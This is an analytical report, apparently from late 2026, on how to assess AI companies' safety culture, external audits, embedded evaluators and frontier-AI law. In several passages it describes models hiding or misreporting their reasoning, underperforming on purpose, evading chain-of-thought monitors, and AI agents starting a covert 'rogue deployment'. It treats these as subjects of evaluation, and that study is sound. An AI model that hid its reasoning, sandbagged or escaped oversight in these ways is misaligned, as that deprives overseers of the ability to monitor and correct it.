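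Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted safety climate somewhat better (−0.29) than climate predicted future injuries (−0.24), though the difference was small. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their company's precautions, so a bad score may reflect an accident everyone already knows about. But Clarke found a reliable link between climate and accidents only in studies that counted accidents after the survey, which suggests that low scores also give some warning of later accidents.

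Beus and colleagues also found that predictions weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. Questionnaires that included items on subjects other than climate exaggerated the link between climate and injuries. Of the parts of climate, workers' perception of managers' commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries, much as Zohar's early work would suggest. An assessor with room for only a few questions should probably ask about managers' commitment to safety.

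Most of the injuries in these studies happened to the workers themselves and were common ones such as falls and cuts. Rare disasters may have different causes. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its refining processes were safe. AI disasters would resemble refinery explosions more than falls, and most of the victims would be people outside the company. The meta-analyses are therefore weak evidence about AI companies, even though they are the best available evidence on whether climate surveys predict anything.

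### Boeing's survey before the crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American aviation regulator had delegated part of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, who were therefore checking their own employer's work.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, about four months before the regulator approved the first MAX. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

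The respondents' job was to object when something was wrong. If nearly a third of them fear the consequences of reporting pressure, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that pressure is low. A summary could still have presented the results as fairly good, because most respondents didn't report either problem. The survey couldn't have identified the software fault, and it doesn't prove that pressure caused the crashes. Without comparable figures from other manufacturers, it is also hard to know whether 39% was unusual. But the survey gave managers a reason to investigate while there was still time to change the aircraft.

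After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The reviewers read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. They published their report in February 2024, weeks after a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. They found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had channels for reporting problems, but employees doubted that these would protect them from retaliation.

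A review of Boeing's policies alone would have found the reporting channels but missed employees' doubts about them. The experts also had legal backing, which no outside assessor of an AI company's culture has had.

### What AI companies promise people who speak up

SaferAI scored safety culture by looking for written commitments about leaders setting an example, attention to risk throughout the company, and freedom to speak up. A company with commitments like Anthropic's could therefore earn the same 63% even if its staff were afraid to speak up.

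OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other leading AI company, and expanded it from three pages to 13 about a year later. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, reviewed the new version in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It called the policy the most comprehensive in the industry and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of the initiative's 13 recommendations.

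OpenAI now treats AI safety concerns, such as a breach of its Preparedness Framework, as a separate category. It promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and give an update within 30. In retaliation cases, it also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case. An auditor could use dated records to check whether OpenAI met each commitment.

However, AIWI found no appeals process, no binding language making protection against retaliation enforceable beyond what the law requires, and no commitment to report to the board on how the system performs. It also couldn't tell how independent the compliance team was from lawyers and executives. Anthropic had published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026.

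AIWI warns that reporting a problem internally may put the employee at greater risk, citing research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Most people who raise a concern probably tell their employer first, so internal whistleblowers would make up most retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going to a regulator. But AIWI is right that a written policy alone doesn't make reporting safe.

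Companies also vary in how willing they are to discuss the subject. The questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) included 15 questions on whistleblowing policies. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they would support internal whistleblowing channels. A company may have legal reasons to object to outsiders contacting its staff, but such a letter would also discourage people from answering a survey.

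### Leaving, and what leavers can say

Former employees can speak in interviews without fear of dismissal, but contracts can still silence them. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticizing the company publicly. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

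An assessor who had interviewed OpenAI's former staff before that would have heard fewer complaints than they had, and might have concluded that they left happy. Assessors therefore need to see exit agreements before they interpret former employees' silence. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

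Departures are also hard to interpret on their own. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement. The resignation is evidence of serious disagreement about the company's direction, but the replies suggest that at least some staff felt able to criticise Anthropic in public. If no staff criticise a company publicly, they might have no complaints or might be afraid to voice them.

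An assessor could learn more from departures by comparing how often safety researchers and other researchers of similar seniority leave. The comparison matters because AI companies constantly hire one another's staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the last week of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

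OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't disclose details.

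The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor and, according to the letter, removed sensitive details before sharing material.

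*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a letter in which 20 members of Congress asked OpenAI what three researchers had shared and with whom. According to the letter, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them simply for privacy.

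Outsiders can't tell from this evidence whether OpenAI retaliated. An assessor with access could check whether any other employees who had broken the same rules in similar ways, but hadn't raised safety concerns, kept their jobs. The assessor would also need to know when the investigation began, who ordered it and whether OpenAI had told staff clearly what they could share with METR. The researchers say the rules for the Hugging Face investigation were still developing while they worked on it.

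Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees who don't know them may conclude that they could lose their jobs for talking to outsiders. Korbak and colleagues report that people they worked with at OpenAI have become afraid to speak. They have a stake in that account, but confidential interviews could check it. An assessor could also compare how often staff raised concerns and contacted outside safety organisations before and after the dismissals. The three feared that OpenAI would use their case to limit outsiders' access, but the company went ahead with its first embedded assessments in November.

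Earlier events probably affect how staff interpret the dismissals. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. The congressional letter also alleges that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for models to ship on time. If the messages still exist, this is one of the easier claims about culture to check.

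### How much staff testimony can prove

In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reported on a study for the US government that found significant worries among staff at some leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter of concern in July 2026.

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would put profit before safety, and several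 thought executives had lost touch with the risks.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but can't show how common a view is among thousands of employees. People with serious worries are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But a confidential conversation can produce specific information that a staff survey doesn't cover. Mills's sources described the most advanced internal models hiding their reasoning or giving misleading accounts of it, a claim that an assessor with access could investigate.

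Mills also reported the companies' replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, it said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. A delay like that is better evidence of priorities than a statement, but an assessor would want to know how long it lasted and what the company gave up.

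*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study that found AI workers keeping quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" can include many people outside the companies that build frontier models, so the finding is at best a reason to check whether employees at those companies also keep quiet.

Brundage and colleagues found no direct assessment of safety culture, but AIWI has since come closer to one with an anonymous survey. It is open to employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. The short version takes five minutes, and the extended version adds another ten. Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for.

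This design protects participants but limits what the results can show. AIWI recruits volunteers, so it can't calculate how well the results represent any company's staff, and it doesn't plan to compare companies. To keep out impostors without asking for names, it uses questions only insiders should be able to answer and checks how people move through the questionnaire. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it doesn't collect identifying data, but a nervous employee would want that clarified before taking part.

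### Methods for small, fast-growing companies

Surveys developed for factories need some changes to work at an AI company. For example, growth alone can make the results misleading. Suppose 400 employees give an average score of 3.4, and a year later the company has 800. If the original staff haven't changed their minds but the newcomers average 4.2, the company's score rises to 3.8. Managers might then announce an improvement even though the original staff saw none. Reporting results by length of service would reveal this, as long as the groups were large enough to protect people's identities.

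Employees who own shares gain when a launch goes well, which could make them more tolerant of risk even without pressure from managers. A survey could then find high confidence and strong agreement in a company that takes too many risks. Some questions should therefore test employees' judgement rather than ask how comfortable they feel. Assessors could describe a release with an unfinished evaluation and ask staff whether it should go ahead, then compare the answers with the company's own framework.

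Small teams make interviews more practical than surveys. An assessor can speak to every member of a 12-person evaluation team, whereas even an average from 12 questionnaires may reveal who said what. Meeting observation and document review also transfer well to AI companies, because they don't need a large workforce and they concern decisions that these companies make frequently. Maturity scales work best for starting a conversation, since nobody has shown that a "proactive" AI company causes less harm than a "calculative" one.

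The lack of recorded accidents is harder to overcome. Researchers needed many injuries across many workplaces to find the modest correlations in the meta-analyses, and there are only a few frontier AI companies. Assessors can use smaller incidents and near misses instead, but staff reports of these may fall either because there are fewer problems or because people have stopped mentioning them.

Automated monitoring can help separate these explanations. Suppose that in March it detects 40 incidents that staff also knew about, and staff had reported 30 of them. In October it again detects 40 such incidents, but staff had reported only 12. The number of incidents hasn't changed, but the share that staff reported has fallen from 75% to 30%. The assessor should then find out why, starting with the employees who knew about the 28 unreported incidents.

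## Outside audits, embedded assessors and legal duties

An AI company controls access to staff interviews, incident logs and the drafts behind a release decision, so outsiders see only what the company allows or the law compels it to share. Two audits can therefore reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to let readers tell such audits apart.

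### Four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can detect | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company says |
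| 2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of the model's workings; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | That the sample is representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| 3, high | Several years | The weights of every model; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major training runs that the company hasn't disclosed | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
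| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; inspections at short notice; logs that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | That nobody is using a completely new way to cheat |

At level 1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, do limited red-teaming, read what the company gives them and ask key staff who reports to whom. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. This conclusion is weak evidence about the company's other systems, and it soon goes out of date.

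At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests to see whether they get the same results. They also check that customers are getting the model under audit, and compare release checklists and escalation logs with what staff say happens in practice.

Level 3 auditors follow decisions about training, releases and safety exceptions as managers make them. They also track what the company's processors were doing, known as compute accounting, so that a secret training run would show up as unexplained computing time. Level 4 borrows from arms control and assumes the company may be trying hard to cheat. Inspectors arrive unannounced, and the chips provide cryptographic evidence of what they are running. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need this kind of audit before either could rely on an agreement about AI safety.

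The eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms is a useful test of the scheme. A level 1 auditor of the public product would have found the biological classifiers working. A level 2 auditor would have found the gap only if the sample included the contractor platforms. A level 3 auditor should have found it, because the auditor would have had to account for the computing power used by 133 million exchanges.

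Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by early to mid-2026. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

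### METR's review for Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early assessment at about level 1. METR, a non-profit, checked Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic shared an unredacted draft, an internal team's critique of it and sample data from its alignment tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability, and that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose.

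Anthropic first answered on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain-of-thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may simply stop writing them down, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will then miss them. METR asked for details, which led Anthropic to investigate further, find that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report. Anthropic's original mistake seems to have been honest.

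METR also wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had done only one interview before publishing. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It also relied solely on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a breach of the company's policy related to sabotage.

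An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant problems with Anthropic's report. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant problems. METR still thought that Opus 4 might be able to hide simple misaligned reasoning, but agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential information and made no changes.

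The review took about ten weeks, and METR saw more documents than level 1 requires. But much of the evidence was the company's own statements, so the conclusion warrants roughly level 1 confidence.

METR's later reviews were less favourable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

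### Employee-like access at Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works temporarily inside a company, with access that ordinary testers lack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research adds that risk often comes from how a company runs its models, for example when its monitors don't cover every place it uses AI.

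In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members. The evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

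Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

Even narrow redaction categories can cover a lot of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

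Anthropic has therefore kept an important part of its pledge. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The arrangement with METR covers safety practices and risk management, which would allow METR to examine governance as well as models. Anthropic compares this arrangement to the way bank regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks, although those examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them.

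### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest project with published terms, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. It will look at whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

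*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning reward in training without doing the task as intended). They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

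*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two, METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed. METR has also tentatively agreed to test the monitors again, after trying to get past them in an earlier exercise. Goodfire, which specialises in studying the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

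The four organisations have eight tasks between them, counting each of Apollo Research's questions separately:

| Main subject | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Models and their training | Apollo Research's questions on training, tests and internal use; METR's study of the training run; Goodfire's study of model internals |
| Monitoring | Apollo Research's question on detection; METR's test of the monitors |
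| OpenAI's own evaluations | Transluce's review |

Five of the eight pilots are mainly about models. METR's study of the training run will also provide some evidence about the monitors, and Transluce may learn how carefully OpenAI tests its models, which is partly a matter of risk governance. But none of the announced tasks covers who approves releases, how the platform handles abusive accounts, or whether staff feel able to object. The pilots will therefore add most to model assessment, which was already the most common kind, though two of them will test monitoring far more closely than outsiders usually can.

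### What the assessors can publish

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Its complete findings, including those it can't publish, will go to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that Zico Kolter chairs. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about restrictions.

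Apollo Research plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say in interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

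This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it works badly for subjects like safety culture. An employee's account of a tense meeting may have no document to support it, and the company is being asked to confirm something that could embarrass it.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision, since publishing the finding gives an attacker nothing to use.

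Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators, such as independence and access. If several evaluators used it, readers could compare their terms directly instead of gathering them from four sets of announcements, as they must now.

### Is this employee-level access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment, though he welcomes them and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

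The most specific criticism comes from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation.

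The company is therefore likely to notice an employee who raises a serious concern with Apollo Research. After September's dismissals, some staff may decide not to raise their concerns. The restriction probably matters less for questions about training data, which the assessors can inspect themselves.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing key safety claims. The company also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Starting small is sensible when a mistake could leak a model's weights or a customer's data, but that risk doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September, or why Anthropic could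 offer METR more a month later.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale think OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definite finding. An inconclusive result would not mean that OpenAI had passed the assessment. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do.

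### Has level 2 arrived?

By mid-2026, the closest thing to a level 2 audit was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products. It asked whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

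This was an advance in scope, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But the assessment covered only a month, and each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. METR says it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

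The forecast was therefore too optimistic. Auditors got the kind of access level 2 requires in October, at one company, and Apollo Research may come close to that level on its own subject when its pilot ends in 2027. None of these projects yet combines months of work with repeated internal tests, checks on the deployed model and a broad review of governance. Giving a whole audit one grade can also hide differences between subjects. METR may have had better than level 2 access to evidence about research at Anthropic, but that doesn't show how closely anyone has examined Anthropic's account bans.

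### What the law requires

All these assessments depend on the companies' consent. Legal and political commitments now cover some of the same ground:

| Rule | Layers it reaches | Who checks | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Models, safeguards, security, governance and risk culture | Outside evaluators for models; the EU's AI Office for compliance generally | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are law |
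| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, security, internal use, governance and whistleblowing | State officials; the law requires no outside audit | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | Yes, from January 2027 |
| White House accord | Model safety, technical controls and board oversight | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its own board | No |

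The EU Code's commitments extend furthest beyond the model itself. Signatories promise to protect their model weights, assign responsibility for risk at each level of the company, give those responsible enough resources, and report serious incidents. They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The signs the Code suggests looking for include anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people actually use.

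But the Code requires outside evaluators only for models, so a company can run the culture survey itself. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that breach the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

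California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company secures unreleased weights, how its internal governance ensures that staff apply the framework, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which customers do not see. The companies must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk.

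SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This could discourage companies from making ambitious promises, since a vague framework is harder to break. The law partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of materially changing its framework. This rule would have covered the kind of unexplained edits that SaferAI found at xAI and Google DeepMind.

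SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees who work on serious risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large companies must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors and officers at least quarterly. An assessor could use the dates of those updates to check whether the channel works, although a company could send every update on time and still ignore the concern.

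New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. New York's resembles California's but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's new office will assess large developers and publish annual reports, so the state could supervise developers more actively than California does, depending on the office's staff and budget.

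Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a White House accord in September 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists their commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

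The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet the December date by signing a contract for a two-year audit. "External auditor" may also mean very little. OpenAI has presented its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, but they leave out most of what a company audit would cover. The board meeting could be more useful if directors receive evidence that managers haven't filtered, as they will from Transluce.

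### Should the law regulate companies or models?

These rules differ in what triggers them. The EU's strictest duties apply when a model is sufficiently capable, California's when both the model and the company are large, and the accord's when a company is one of the six it names. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should focus on the companies. Both later co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which has 48 authors.

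Training compute is a weak trigger for legal duties. Companies increasingly improve models after the main training run, or let them use more computing power while answering. A model can therefore become dangerous without crossing the compute threshold, while a harmless one may exceed it. A trigger based on something like annual spending on AI research would change less often and would spare start-ups and universities.

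They also argue that rules about each model's properties don't fit some of the failures the law is meant to control. Stolen weights, careless internal use and a badly run training programme are failures of a company, and may involve several models or none that the public has heard of. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's missing filters strengthen this argument, since both problems arose away from the public product.

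A law that applied only to big spenders would miss a small company that built a dangerous model. Such a company might distil a larger company's model, find a cheaper method, or start from published weights. If it then released its own weights, nobody could recall them. Companies might also split themselves up to stay below the spending threshold.

Lawmakers can deal with restructuring by counting affiliated companies together, as California does for revenue. Small developers are a harder problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other triggers may have to supplement theirs, and this seems the best answer. It makes sense to attach security, governance and whistleblowing duties to companies, because these duties need a company to carry them out. But dangerous weights need testing before release, whoever trained them. California instead requires a company to meet both conditions of its combined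 trigger, so a firm with $50 million in revenue avoids the law's heaviest duties even if its model is dangerous.

### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after revealing that it had overstated profits and hidden debts for years in accounts that Andersen had approved.

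Consulting fees can't fully explain Andersen's failure at Enron, because the $25 million a year it earned from the audit was already a strong reason to keep the client happy. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron, they noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. The usual lesson is that auditors shouldn't sell consulting to the companies they audit, and Congress banned most of it in 2002.

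Enron had influence over its auditor, Andersen, through personnel as well as money. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron's accounts. Several of Enron's senior finance staff had also come from Andersen, so the auditors were checking the work of former colleagues.

Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and new ways of paying auditors. The Enron case suggests that disclosure is the weakest of these. Enron published what it paid Arthur Andersen for auditing and for other services months before it collapsed, and few people acted on the information. Cooling-off periods would have reduced the movement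 of staff between the two firms, but only a change in who paid Andersen would have removed its reason to keep Enron happy.

Some AI evaluators look much more independent than Andersen if judged by their fees. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and a place to work. But AI companies also give evaluators access to models, which money can't easily replace. METR says on its website that the companies it works with have provided this access along with free tokens for using the models, and that it uses both for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also admits that its need for good relationships affected which redactions it challenged in early 2026.

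Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval. The agreement lets OpenAI screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable because they will see its secrets. But Bass's case shows why a client's influence over an assessor's staffing should be monitored. Transluce could publish the number of people OpenAI rejected, as it plans to publish refusals of access.

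Goodfire's pilot is closer to Andersen's consulting than to its auditing. The pilot's main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent check. Accenture's role at Anthropic raises a similar question about independence, because the two companies announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025. Anthropic itself says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

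At levels 3 and 4, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. AI companies could, for example, pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to assign auditors. That would have removed Andersen's reason to please Enron. It would help METR or Apollo Research less, because they would still need the company's permission for access unless the law gave auditors a right to it.

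## Combining evidence from several layers

An auditor with good access might finish the year with a jailbreak count, a sample of account bans, penetration test results, board minutes and notes from 40 interviews. Someone then has to judge the risk from all this evidence. For controls that block attacks, the usual method is to multiply their failure rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers of defence without calculating how much protection each one adds.

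### The arithmetic of layered defences

Suppose an attack has to get past a model's refusals, a classifier and account monitoring, and each of the three misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

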